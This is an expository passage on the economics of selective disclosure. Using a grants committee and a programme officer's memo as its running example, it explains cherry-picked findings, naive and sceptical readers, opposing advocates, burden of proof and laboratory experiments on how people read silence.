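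The size of the file has a less regular effect. When the memo has three slots, the committee does better as the file grows from three findings to five, but worse when it grows to ten. By fifty findings, the memo is worthless. Farina and colleagues attribute this to two opposing forces they call the imitation effect and the revelation effect.

A larger pool makes it easier to pass off a bad project as a good one. A sender with a bad project can fill the page with three favourable findings 3% of the time when the file holds three findings, 16% when it holds five and 62% when it holds ten.

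A larger pool of findings makes a memo that includes an unfavourable one rarer but far more informative. Suppose the memo shows two favourable findings and one unfavourable one. If the file held three findings, the chance that the project is good is 0.70, which is mildly good news. If it held five, the chance is 0.30, because the officer evidently searched all five and couldn't find a third good one. If it held ten, the chance is 0.006. This gain in information is the stronger of the two effects while such memos are still common, but eventually they become too rare for it to matter.

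In the urn game, where the balls are lettered A to D, Farina and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess. When the sender shows three balls, their theory predicts a correlation of 0.70 from a pool of three, 0.85 from a pool of ten and 0.24 from a pool of fifty. When the sender shows one ball, it predicts 0.48 from a pool of one, 0.45 from ten and 0.05 from fifty. They later tested these predictions with students. A pool of ten hurts the committee with three slots, but it helps the receiver in the three-ball game because A balls are rare in the yellow urn, so a sender with that urn seldom finds three of them in ten draws.

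### Limiting the writer's choice

A foundation that required officers to fill every slot would do almost nothing to reduce selection, because an officer with ten findings and three slots nearly always fills all three already. Farina and colleagues make the same point about mandatory disclosure when the pool is much larger than the capacity. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selection, because selection is hard to detect.

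The foundation could instead restrict which findings an officer may choose from. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) showed that, under certain circumstances, rules limiting an informed party's freedom to choose what to disclose make disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions.

In the table's example, when the officer can choose any three of ten findings to report, the committee is right 69% of the time. If the foundation names in advance three findings that every memo must report, the figure rises to 78%. If the foundation names five and lets the officer choose three of them, the figure is 84%. Some discretion is better than none here because the officer will use it to look for favourable findings, and the committee learns something when she can't find enough.

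The foundation has to write the list before anyone sees the file, or whoever writes the list can do the selecting instead. The calculation also treats the findings as interchangeable, but some real findings matter more than others. If half the tutors quit within a year and staff turnover isn't on the list, the rule itself keeps the most important finding out of the memo.

### When the best of many is better than a random one

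A favourable finding about a bad project looks exactly like one about a good project. Measurements on a fine scale can help tell the projects apart, because the best result from a good project will usually be higher than the best result from a bad one.

Suppose the tutoring pilot ran in ten schools. The gain in each school is the project's true effect plus chance variation, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. A committee that sees one randomly chosen school has an estimate with a standard error of 5 points. Suppose instead that the officer reports the best school of the ten. Chance variation adds 7.7 points to that school's gain on average. A sceptical committee subtracts 7.7 points and gets an estimate with a standard error of 2.9 points. It therefore learns more about the true effect from the best school than from a randomly chosen one.

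This is because very high values are so rare under a normal distribution that the best of ten usually falls within a narrow band. If the chance variation has a longer upper tail, the best school's result may be an extreme outlier. With an exponential distribution and the same standard deviation, the best of ten has a standard error of 6.2 points even after the committee subtracts the average bonus, so selection makes the estimate less accurate.

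*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives a general condition for when selection helps or harms the reader. It concerns the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of drawing that value or a lower one. A better state of the world changes this rate by some factor. If the factor is larger at high values than at low ones, the reader always does better with the highest values from a larger sample than with the same number of random values. If the factor is smaller at high values, the reader always does worse. Slides from an earlier presentation (Sorensen, 2017) list three cases: selection benefits the reader when the noise is logistic, harms the reader when it is exponential, and makes no difference when it follows the Gumbel distribution. It makes no difference in the Gumbel case because the highest of several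 draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by an amount the reader can subtract.

This argument counts against the view that cherry-picking always destroys information, but it depends heavily on the reader knowing the size of the pool. If the committee thinks the pilot ran in three schools when it ran in ten, it will subtract 4.2 points instead of 7.7 and overestimate the effect by 3.5 points.

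### Which claim to check

So far the reader could trust every finding on the page. Now suppose the officer can write whatever she likes, and a committee member has time to check only one claim.

Glazer and Rubinstein studied this problem in 2004, and in 2006 they studied a version where the sender decides what the receiver sees. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2018), Burdea, Montero and Sefton explain both models with a card game. The sender holds two cards, each worth from 1 to 9, and the hand is good if they total at least 11. The sender wants the receiver to accept any hand. The receiver can see one card and wants to accept only good hands.

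If the sender chooses the card, she shows the higher one. The receiver should accept if it is a 7 or more, because seven of the thirteen hands whose higher card is a 7 are good, compared with only three of the eleven whose higher card is a 6. With this rule, the receiver makes 15 mistakes over the 81 possible hands, accepting bad ones such as 7 and 1 and rejecting good ones such as 6 and 5. A receiver who saw a random card and accepted on a 6 or more would make 20 mistakes. With a pool of only two cards, the revelation effect outweighs the imitation effect, so the receiver gains from letting the sender choose.

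In the 2004 version, the sender announces both values, truthfully or not, and the receiver picks a card to check. Glazer and Rubinstein found that the best rule the receiver can commit to in advance is to check the higher claim and accept if it is true and high enough. A sender with a 7 and a 1 then reports the 7 correctly and exaggerates the 1. Under this rule, the receiver accepts the same hands as when the sender chose the card, so he neither gains nor loses by choosing it himself.

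In this equilibrium, the receiver checks the claim that is most likely to be true because he needs to know whether the sender has one very strong card, and most hands with one are good. He expects the lower claim to be inflated and does not rely on it.

The rule can also be an equilibrium without commitment, but only if senders with bad hands spread their lies over different claims, so that a 3 becomes a 6, a 2 becomes a 5 and a 1 becomes a 4. They have no particular reason to do this. Suppose instead that every sender with a 7 and a low card claims a 7 and a 4, the smallest lie that makes the hand good. Then the claim could come from a 7 with a 4, a 3, a 2 or a 1, and only the first of these hands is good, so the receiver should reject it even after confirming the 7. And if only the sender with a 7 and a 1 lied by claiming a 7 and a 4, the receiver would do better to check the 4.

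*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a seller who cannot prove anything but can suggest which of a product's features the buyer should inspect. Each feature is good or bad, and the buyer has time to inspect one. Suppose there are four features, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and the product is worth 1 for each good feature and costs 1.5. A buyer who gets no advice inspects a random feature, buys if it is good, and so buys half the time. If the seller says which feature is best, the buyer inspects that one and buys 80% of the time.

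The buyer knows why the seller recommended that feature, but he still gains slightly more on average by following the advice (0.80) than by inspecting a feature at random (0.75). At a price above about 1.67, he would do better to inspect one of the other features, so this equilibrium no longer holds. The seller can then point to a group of two or three features without saying which is best. The buyer picks one from the group at random, and he learns more from a good result because the group is closer to the average feature. At a price above about 2.33, no advice can help the seller.

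A seller cannot credibly tell a buyer which feature of her product is worst. At a high enough price, only a good result on a weak feature would persuade the buyer, so a seller with a good product would like him to inspect a weak feature. But if buyers believed what sellers said, every seller would claim that her product's best feature was its worst. An officer who writes "judge us on our weakest result" has the same problem, so a committee member who wants a hard test has to choose it himself.

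Checking only one feature also limits how well a buyer can tell good products from slightly worse ones. A seller with two good features can copy the message of a seller with three, and the buyer will notice only if he inspects the feature that differs. Ball and Gao show that, in any equilibrium, products with two good features therefore sell at least two thirds as often as products with three.

### Passing selected evidence along

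The officer may also have received her findings from someone who had already selected them. Antić and Pei model a chain of people who each observe one new piece of evidence about an unchanging fact, and may also receive evidence from their predecessor. Each person decides how hard to work, then chooses which evidence to pass on. Everyone wants their successor to be optimistic, because optimistic people work harder. Antić and Pei give the examples of parents who tell their children stories about the rewards of study, and managers who do the same with new staff.

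Each hand-over succeeds with probability δ. If it fails, the successor receives nothing and the collection starts again. A successor can count the pieces she receives, but she doesn't know their original order or how long ago the last failure was. She therefore doesn't know how many pieces her predecessors dropped.

Suppose successive programme officers draw findings from the urn described earlier, and each passes on the As and Bs but drops the Cs and Ds. A single B has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of the red urn, so it seems worth passing on. But each extra finding also tells the successor that the chain included one more stretch during which officers may have dropped Cs and Ds. These stretches tend to be longer if the urn is yellow, since Cs and Ds make up 70% of the yellow urn and 30% of the red one. Each stretch multiplies the odds by

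(1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.3δ)

If nine hand-overs in ten succeed, this factor is 0.51. Passing on a B then multiplies the successor's odds by 1.25 × 0.51 = 0.63, so the officer does better to drop it. She has a reason to pass on Bs only if at most 43% of hand-overs succeed. An A still raises the odds despite the suspicion it causes, but by much less. If officers pass on only As and nine hand-overs in ten succeed, each A multiplies the odds by 1.7 instead of 4.5.

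Antić and Pei prove that as hand-overs along a chain become almost certain to succeed, the people in it drop everything except the most favourable kind of evidence. In Dye's model, by contrast, a sender who is more likely to hold evidence discloses more of it. Dye's sender has at most one piece, so showing it proves that she is hiding nothing, whereas showing one more piece in the chain suggests that more is missing.

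The proof covers equilibria in which a successor becomes more optimistic when a stronger piece of evidence replaces a weaker one, or in which each person passes on everything above some cut-off. Without either condition, many other outcomes are possible. In one, officers pass on only Bs, because a successor who saw an A would conclude that somebody had hidden a great deal.

Antić and Pei show that more information reaches a successor as hand-overs become more reliable (as δ rises), provided that everybody uses the same fixed cut-off and it is the lowest one that can hold in equilibrium. She sees fewer kinds of evidence, but the pieces come from a longer history, and she can learn from how many there are. She still cannot recover what her predecessors dropped. A committee member who distrusts a memo can ask the officer for her file, but if the officer inherited it from a chain of earlier officers,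 it contains only what they chose to pass on and what she found herself.

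## What theory predicts for naive readers and for opposed writers

To get from three favourable findings to 0.62, the sceptical committee member had to know the size of the file and how the officer picked from it, and then work out two binomial sums. A naive reader multiplies three likelihood ratios and stops at 0.93. Written out, the two rules are

sceptical: odds after = odds before × (chance that a good project produces this page) / (chance that a bad project produces this page)

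naive: odds after = odds before × the likelihood ratio of every finding on the page

Under the naive rule, a reader given an empty page has nothing to multiply his odds by, so they stay the same. Selection neglect and a failure to infer anything from silence are therefore the same mistake in this formula. Farina and colleagues define their naive receiver similarly, as someone who applies Bayes' theorem correctly but is wrong about the sender's strategy.

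### An audience of both kinds

Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The officer knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, and her grant equals the reader's estimate of it. If every reader were sceptical, she would disclose any quality above zero. Suppose instead that a share n of readers are naive and value the project at 0.5 if she stays silent, and that she can't tell which kind of reader will open her memo.

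She will stay silent below some threshold t. Sceptical readers know this, so they value silence at t/2. An officer exactly at the threshold expects the same grant from silence as from proof:

t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, which gives t = n/(1 + n)

When half of the readers are naive, officers below one third stay silent.

| Share of readers who are naive | Threshold for silence | Average quality of silent projects | Naive reader's overestimate of a silent project | The same, averaged over all projects |
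|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the 50% row, a naive reader overpays a silent officer by a third of a full grant on average. The excess goes to the officers with the worst projects. An officer with a worthless project can expect 0.33, while any officer above the threshold gets exactly what her project is worth.

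Sceptical readers value silent projects at 0.17, which is right on average, but they can't tell apart the projects with quality below one third. Without the naive readers, they would have learned the quality of every project. A sceptical reader who funds projects of quality 0.2 or more rejects every silent officer's project, including the 40% that meet his threshold.

The table also shows a benefit in the other direction, from sophisticated readers to naive ones. A naive reader loses much less when only one reader in ten is naive, because the other nine give most officers a reason to disclose. This protection doesn't hold in general. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) shows that neither sophisticated consumers nor competition between firms necessarily protects naive consumers. In its model, a large number of sophisticated consumers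 is even one of the conditions under which firms exploit naive ones, and campaigns to educate consumers can make matters worse. Mandatory disclosure restores efficiency in that model but shifts gains from consumers to firms.

### Partly naive readers

So far each reader has been either wholly naive or wholly sceptical. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) lets everyone be partly naive. The name comes from the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay because they don't allow for the bad news implied by everyone else's lower bids. A player in this model correctly predicts how often other people take each action, but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. The size of this error, χ, runs from 0 (fully rational) to 1 (fully cursed).

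Their first example is a used car with a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a lemon would accept the price, so a rational buyer refuses. A buyer with χ above two thirds wants to buy, because she thinks owners of good cars sometimes sell at that price too.

The model implies a simple formula for beliefs:

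belief after = (1 − χ) × correct belief + χ × belief before

Applied to the silent officer, this gives χ × 1/2 + (1 − χ) × t/2, the mixed-audience equation with χ in place of n, so the threshold is χ/(1 + χ). Eyster and Rabin derive its mirror image for politicians who won't lie to voters but don't feel obliged to tell them everything, such as a candidate who says he hasn't used cocaine in the past 25 years but won't discuss the years before.

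Officers behave identically in the two models, but readers don't. With n at one half, half the readers value silence at 0.5 and the others at 0.17, whereas with χ at one half, all readers value it at 0.33. An experimenter could not tell which model was right from how often senders stay silent, and would have to ask individual readers for their estimates. If a reader's loss is the square of his error, as in Farina and colleagues' game, the average loss is 0.022 in the mixed audience and 0.012 in the cursed one, because a few large errors add more to the average than many moderate ones.

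### Readers who stop thinking too soon

A third approach supposes that people follow the unraveling argument for only a few steps. A reader who takes no steps values silence at 0.5, so an officer who expects this reader hides anything below 0.5. A reader who expects that officer values silence at 0.25, so an officer who expects this second reader hides only what is below 0.25. Each further step halves the threshold. This approach treats the steps as people's actual reasoning, whereas the original argument used them only to explain its result.

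Limited reasoning can make readers too harsh on silence, whereas in a mixed or cursed audience, readers who misjudge silence are always too generous. Suppose an officer stays silent about every project worth less than 0.5, but her reader expects her to stay silent only about those worth less than 0.25. He values a project she is silent about at 0.125, although such projects are worth 0.25 on average, because he thinks she reasoned further than she did. Limited reasoning also makes it natural for errors to shrink with practice, as people learn to reason one step further, whereas the mixed-audience account holds the share of naive readers fixed.

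The three approaches disagree more about selection. A reader who takes no steps treats three favourable findings as a random draw and reaches 0.93. An officer who expects this picks her best three, and a reader who expects *that* reaches 0.62. The chain then ends, since picking the best three is also the officer's best reply to a sceptical reader. Selection takes only one step of strategic thought, and silence can take many. If short reasoning were the whole problem, readers would correct for selection more easily than for silence. (The sums are harder, though, and the reader has to know the size of the file.)

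Taken literally, the cursed formula predicts that readers react too little to a full page of findings, whereas the naive reader reacts far too much. The formula takes a weighted average of the correct belief, 0.62, and the reader's starting belief, 0.50, so a half-cursed reader reaches 0.56 and a fully cursed reader stays at 0.50. Eyster and Rabin define their equilibrium only for games where every player can take every action regardless of what she knows, which excludes memos because an officer can't cite a finding she doesn't have. In their application to politicians, they add the assumption that voters believe whatever a politician reveals about himself. A memo requires a further assumption about what readers infer from three chosen findings. Readers become overconfident if they treat those findings as a random sample, but cursed equilibrium doesn't include that assumption.

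*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) changes the model so that players draw inferences from events they observe and neglect only hypothetical ones. If the memo counts as an observed event, such a reader should interpret it correctly. A bidder has a harder task because, before he has won, he must imagine what he would learn from winning.

### What naivety costs the committee

In the earlier example of the memo with three slots and a file of ten, half of all projects are good. The committee gains 1 from funding a good project and loses 4 from funding a bad one, so it should fund a project only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.8. The foundation sends back any form with an empty slot.

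A naive committee funds every project whose file holds at least three favourable findings, because a full page of them raises its probability that the project is good to 0.93. Out of 100 projects, it funds about 50 good ones, which is nearly all of them, and 31 bad ones, which is 62% of them. It expects to gain 51 but loses 74. A sceptical committee recognises that a full page raises the probability to only 0.62, so it funds nothing and breaks even.

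The naive committee's rule isn't foolish in itself. If somebody had drawn the three findings at random, the same rule would have gained 12.

Accepting incomplete forms makes a naive reader's decisions worse. An officer with only two favourable findings can leave the third slot empty. The naive reader infers nothing from the gap, puts the probability that her project is good at 0.84, and funds it. He now funds 85% of the bad projects. Requiring every slot to be filled barely helps a sceptical reader, but it protects a naive one by forcing officers with too few favourable findings to include an unfavourable one.

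Naive colleagues do less harm to sceptical readers here than they did with the silent officers. An officer with ten findings and room for three shows her best three to naive and sceptical readers alike. A sceptical reader therefore learns as much from her page as he would if every reader were sceptical, though his naive colleagues may still outvote him.

### A second writer who wants the opposite

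The committee could try to make its members more sceptical, or it could ask for a second memo from somebody who wants the project stopped. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for one who is unsophisticated or ill-informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

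In the simplest case, both writers have the whole file and can show any of it. If the committee's estimate is higher than the whole file justifies, the opponent, who wants it lower, can lower it by producing the rest of the file. If the estimate is too low, the officer can raise it in the same way. The estimate can therefore only settle at the level the full file justifies. The committee gets there just by believing the documents, without needing to know how many there were.

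In the memo example, suppose the file holds three favourable findings and seven unfavourable ones. The officer lists the three and the opponent lists the seven. A naive reader takes both lists at face value and multiplies all ten ratios. He gets 0.03, which is the right answer and the same figure that a sceptical reader gave to three findings and seven blanks.

An opponent also fixes the problem in the yes-or-no case, where officers with projects of quality 0.2 or more all wrote "at least 0.2" and got past a bar of 0.6. An opponent who could prove a project's exact quality would do so whenever it was below the bar.

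Competition alone doesn't have this effect. Ten officers who compete for the same money may each have nothing to say about the other nine projects, so each gives a one-sided account of her own. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) ran a laboratory game in which two senders with separate private numbers competed to be chosen by the receiver. They disclosed more than a lone sender did, but receivers' guesses about silent senders were no better. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model senders who collect personal information about consumers or voters and use it to decide what to show them. The effects depend on how much the senders compete and whether the receivers are wary, and selective disclosure can benefit both senders and receivers.

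Even direct opponents may share an interest in leaving something out. Suppose half the tutors quit because the foundation pays its grants late. The officer won't mention the resignations, and the opponent, who also has a grant from the foundation, may not want to embarrass his funder.

### When each side has only three slots

The argument fails if there isn't room for the whole file. Suppose the officer and the opponent may each list up to three findings. If the file holds at least three favourable and three unfavourable findings, the committee sees three of each. The ratios cancel, so a naive reader stays at 0.5. This happens with 62% of projects, good and bad alike. The lists look the same whether the file holds seven favourable findings, which would justify 0.97, or three, which would justify 0.03.

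A sceptical reader does no better than a naive one with those lists, because by symmetry he also reaches 0.5. He does better with the other lists. If the opponent lists only two findings, a sceptical reader concludes that the file holds only two unfavourable findings and that the other eight are favourable, so he reaches 0.99. A naive reader sees three findings against two and reaches 0.70.

With the same stakes as before, the committee's gain or loss per 100 projects is:

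| What the committee reads | Naive committee | Sceptical committee |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's best three | −74 | 0 |
| Three findings drawn at random | 12 | 12 |
| Best three from each side | 7 | 19 |
| Everything from both sides | 33 | 33 |

The opponent helps the naive committee mostly by stopping it from funding bad projects. He does this mainly by returning its belief to 0.5, where it declines to act, so many good projects also go unfunded.

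If the committee cared equally about both kinds of mistake and tossed a coin when it put the probability that a project is good at 0.5, a naive reader of short lists from the officer and an opponent would be right 69% of the time. A sceptical reader who sees only the officer's memo is right equally often, so in this example an opponent with as much space as the officer makes up for the reader's naivety. An opponent who can list only one finding makes no difference when the committee requires a probability of 0.8 to fund a project. Three favourable findings and one unfavourable finding still raise a naive reader's estimate to 0.84, and he funds the same 62% of bad projects as he would without an opponent.

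Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) reach a more hopeful result for trials in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*. In their model, litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and present part of it to a jury. The jury starts out biased and treats this evidence as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, provided that both litigants choose to produce evidence.

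A simple case suggests how two selective parties can balance each other. Suppose the officer and the opponent each visit ten schools, and seven schools in ten show a gain. On average, the officer finds seven favourable results to present and the opponent finds three unfavourable ones. The jury sees seven against three, which is what an honest sample of ten would show on average. Favourable results are easier to find when more schools show a gain, so the lengths of the two lists reflect how common gains are. The balance disappears if the opponent can't afford the visits, or if a rule limits both sides to three results.

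### Claims that one side can only disprove

The officer's most useful statement would be "I found nothing against the project", but she can't prove it. An opponent who has the finding about the tutors can disprove it with one page, so an opponent may help even when neither side can prove much.

Suppose an officer announces a grade from 1 to 5 that nobody can prove, but the opponent can always disprove a grade that is too high. The committee believes the announced grade unless the opponent disproves it, in which case it treats the project as a 1. An officer whose project is a 3 then announces a 3, because a higher claim would drop her to a 1 and the opponent cannot disprove a true claim. The committee learns the exact grade without working out what anybody might be hiding.

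Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study when rules can lead a decision-maker to full and correct conclusions even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little provability is enough when she knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. Their earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives trials, lobbying and corporate proxy contests as examples. In the grading example, the opponent needs evidence against every possible exaggeration. An outsider who has never seen the file won't have that evidence, so the officer can safely announce a 5.

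### Who should bear the burden of proof

Sometimes the committee has to decide even though neither side has produced any evidence. Suppose a study has settled whether the project works, and the two answers are equally likely. The officer has a copy of the study with probability 0.9 and the opponent, independently, with probability 0.5. The officer shows it if it is favourable, and the opponent shows it if it isn't.

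If the project works, the committee sees nothing only when the officer has no copy, which happens 10% of the time. If the project doesn't work, the committee sees nothing only when the opponent has no copy, which happens 50% of the time. After silence from both, the odds that the project works are 0.1 to 0.5, a probability of 0.17. The committee should reject the project, so the burden of proof falls on the officer, who was more likely than the opponent to have a copy.

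A sceptical committee that does this is right 95% of the time. It would be right just as often without the opponent, because it already treats the officer's silence as bad news. The opponent raises accuracy from 72.5% to 85% for a naive committee that tosses a coin when it sees nothing.

If the probabilities are swapped, so that the opponent has a copy with probability 0.9 and the officer with probability 0.5, silence from both means that the project probably works (0.83), and the committee should fund it even though nobody has proved anything. The opponent now helps the sceptical committee as well. It is right 95% of the time with him and only 75% without him, because the officer's silence may simply mean that she has no copy.

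## Laboratory games in which senders can stay silent

Economists have tested how people read silence mainly by paying students to play the disclosure game. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a version similar to the example of the evaluator's five grades. A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender, who can report it or skip. If she reports, the receiver sees the true number. If she skips, he sees a blank, which he has been told can only mean that she chose not to report. He then guesses the number to the nearest half. She earns more when his guess is higher, and he earns more when it is closer to the true number.

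If unraveling worked, every sender with a 2 or more would report, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank.

The 2018 revision of the working paper describes three versions of the game, played by 324 people in the main sessions. Each person played 45 rounds with randomly changing partners. In the first version, Jin and colleagues kept everybody in the same role and gave no feedback between rounds. In the second, roles changed at random, again without feedback. In the third, roles changed and both players learned the true number, the guess and their own earnings after every round.

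| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who report it | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders with a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders with a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders with a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders with a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

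Unraveling is mostly complete but stops at 2. Without feedback, a sender with a 2 gains on average by staying silent, because receivers who see a blank guess about 2.25. A sender with a 3 loses by staying silent, though about a fifth of such senders did so anyway.

A receiver who ignored the sender's choice would guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Without feedback, the average guess was 40% of the way from the correct figure to 3, which corresponds to a χ of 0.4 in the cursed model. In the fixed-role version, receivers who saw a blank earned about 10% less than they would have with the best available guess, and 22% less than they would have under full disclosure. Even the best guess would have earned less than full disclosure, because a blank could stand for several different numbers.

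The result also held with ten numbers instead of five. Among 84 new subjects, the average guess after a blank was 3.4, while the true average was 2.6.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong guesses

A receiver who guesses 3 after a blank may think that silent senders' numbers average 3. Or he may have misread the payoff table, or feel sorry for the sender, whose pay depends on his guess. Jin and colleagues designed the experiment to tell these explanations apart.

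Jin and colleagues looked first at guesses about numbers that were already on the screen, where the receiver has nothing to infer. Most of these guesses were right, but in the fixed-role version, receivers who saw a 5 guessed 4.7 on average. Leaving out a few people who got most of these guesses wrong, Jin and colleagues estimated confusion at 5% to 11%, depending on the version, and generosity at about 4%. These rates are far too low to explain the guesses after a blank. The model fitted well only when receivers in it could also believe, to some degree, that all five numbers were equally likely behind a blank.

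After the last round, receivers estimated how often senders had reported each number. Without feedback, they thought that senders with a 2 had reported it about 27% of the time, when the true figure was above 40%. They also underestimated how often senders had reported 3s. Bayes' theorem converts these estimates into the average number that each receiver should have expected behind a blank. Receivers whose estimates implied a higher average guessed higher, by about 0.7 for each extra point. Much of the error in their guesses therefore came from mistaken beliefs about senders, which they acted on fairly sensibly.

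Oddly, receivers overestimated the numbers behind silence because they were too cynical about senders with middling numbers. They thought more senders with 3s stayed silent than actually did, which made a blank seem less likely to conceal a low number. Sheth found the same pattern in Nottingham, where receivers correctly estimated how often senders revealed low numbers but underestimated how often they revealed intermediate and high ones.

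Senders did much better at predicting receivers. In the fixed-role version they expected an average guess of 2.27 after a blank, and the actual average was 2.24. In the versions with changing roles, people who were naive as receivers were still shrewd when they became senders. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's job is harder because he has to imagine what a sender would have done with each number she might have had.

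They also estimated how naive each receiver was. Most estimates were close to either fully naive or not naive at all, which favours the mixed audience of naive and sceptical readers over the cursed model, in which everyone is partly naive. The evidence is imprecise, though, because a person's guesses are usually consistent with a range of degrees of naivety.

### What feedback does

| Rounds | Guess after a blank, no feedback (fixed roles) | True average | Guess after a blank, with feedback | True average |
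|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.19 | 1.90 |
| 16–30 | 2.21 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 31–45 | 2.18 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

With feedback, the overestimate almost disappeared by the last 15 rounds. Without it, guesses in the fixed-role version drifted down, but so did the numbers that senders hid, and the gap was no smaller at the end than at the start. Changing roles without feedback reduced the gap a little, from 0.58 to 0.42. Once receivers with feedback had become harder to fool, senders responded by reporting their numbers more often. In the last five rounds, every sender with a 3 reported it, as did two thirds of those with a 2.

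People seem to need to see their own mistakes to improve. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed the subjects in both changing-role versions how many times senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. The subjects could use these counts to calculate the exact average behind a blank, but their guesses after a blank did not fall over five more rounds. Among people who had never had feedback, the average guess was 2.13 before they saw the figures and 2.17 afterwards, while the true average was about 1.6. When one further guess paid ten times as much, receivers' percentage losses were about the same as before.

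Some early experiments ended close to full disclosure. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) studied sellers who could disclose an item's quality or auction it "blind". Sheth says the buyers learned to assume the worst during the experiment. According to Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (2018), King and Wallin (1991) also saw full revelation after some learning in a market with an informed seller. These results fit well with the feedback version of the five-number game. Jin and colleagues caution that an auction introduces its own biases, so the comparison is imperfect.

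What people learn in one game may not carry over to another. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018) in which subjects had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of possible numbers to a different set. Learning is even harder for a grants committee, which may wait years to find out how a project turned out and may never find out what the officer left out of her memo. In the laboratory, subjects were told the hidden number within seconds, 45 times.

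### Advice, a familiar setting and a rival

If receivers fail to see the point of the game, another person might explain it to them. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, paired receivers and let them chat for up to 60 seconds before each guessed separately. Another version presented the game as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, which should make the reason for staying silent obvious. Neither change significantly affected receivers' guesses or beliefs. The restaurant story led senders to expect lower guesses, but they didn't disclose more overall.

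Montero and Sheth partly blame senders, because those with intermediate numbers would have earned more by disclosing more often. An experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) supports this explanation. A computer played the receiver, so there was no naive reader to exploit, but participants playing workers still disclosed their productivity less than theory predicts. A reader who treats every silence as calculated will therefore sometimes be unfair to a writer who didn't realize that disclosing would help her.

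Sheth's experiment with competing senders also tested whether comparison makes readers more sceptical. The receiver saw two senders' choices side by side and named the sender he preferred, who then had a 75% chance of being the one paid. Sheth expected one sender's number to make the other's blank look suspicious.

Under this pressure, the share of senders with a 2 who revealed it rose from 25% to 41%, and the share with a 3 who revealed it rose from 71% to 85%. The average withheld number fell from 1.85 to 1.62, but receivers' guesses about withheld numbers did not fall significantly. Receivers earned more than those facing a lone sender only because they saw more numbers and had to guess less often.

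### Vague messages

A sender in these games either tells the whole truth or says nothing, but writers can also be vague. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet gave each sender two coloured cards, which she could show in full, in part or not at all, and varied what she wanted the receiver to think. In some games, certain senders had nothing to gain by passing for someone else, and they overwhelmingly showed both cards. Senders who did want to pass for someone else showed one card or none. Receivers almost never believed anything that the visible card ruled out.

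Behaviour depended heavily on the structure of the sender's incentives. The prediction of full revelation matched more than 80% of behaviour in the simplest games, which had no circular incentives, but only a small share in games that had them. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet illustrate circular incentives with a phone company that has secretly decided whether to start making tablets. If it is going to enter the market, it wants its rival to think it isn't, so that the rival doesn't prepare. If it is staying out, it wants the rival to waste money preparing. The rival can't simply assume the worst, because the company could be hiding either decision. Receivers did worse in games like this, and senders with something to hide did better.

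A memo that argues for funding is closer to the simple games.

Wording also affects what receivers infer. Jin and colleagues report that in an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011), senders with middling information sometimes chose vague messages, and receivers drew the wrong conclusions from them. In *Spin Doctors* (2021), Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found that many, but not all, receivers read absent or vague information sceptically, and that their ability to do so depended on the language the sender used.

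### When the sceptical reading is unwelcome

A committee member may want the tutoring project to be good, perhaps because he spoke up for it last year. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) tested whether such a wish weakens scepticism. Senders told receivers about a rank. For some receivers, the rank was a noisy measure of how they had done on an IQ test compared with other people, and for the rest it was meaningless.

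Suppose a receiver has to guess their rank on an IQ test. If the sender earns more when the receiver guesses a good rank, and she writes "you came fourth or better", the sceptical reading is fourth, just as "at least six apples" meant exactly six. That conclusion is unwelcome. If she instead earns more when the receiver guesses a bad rank, and she writes "you came third or worse", the sceptical reading is third, which is the most flattering rank the message allows. The two inferences are equally difficult, but the receiver would rather not make the first.

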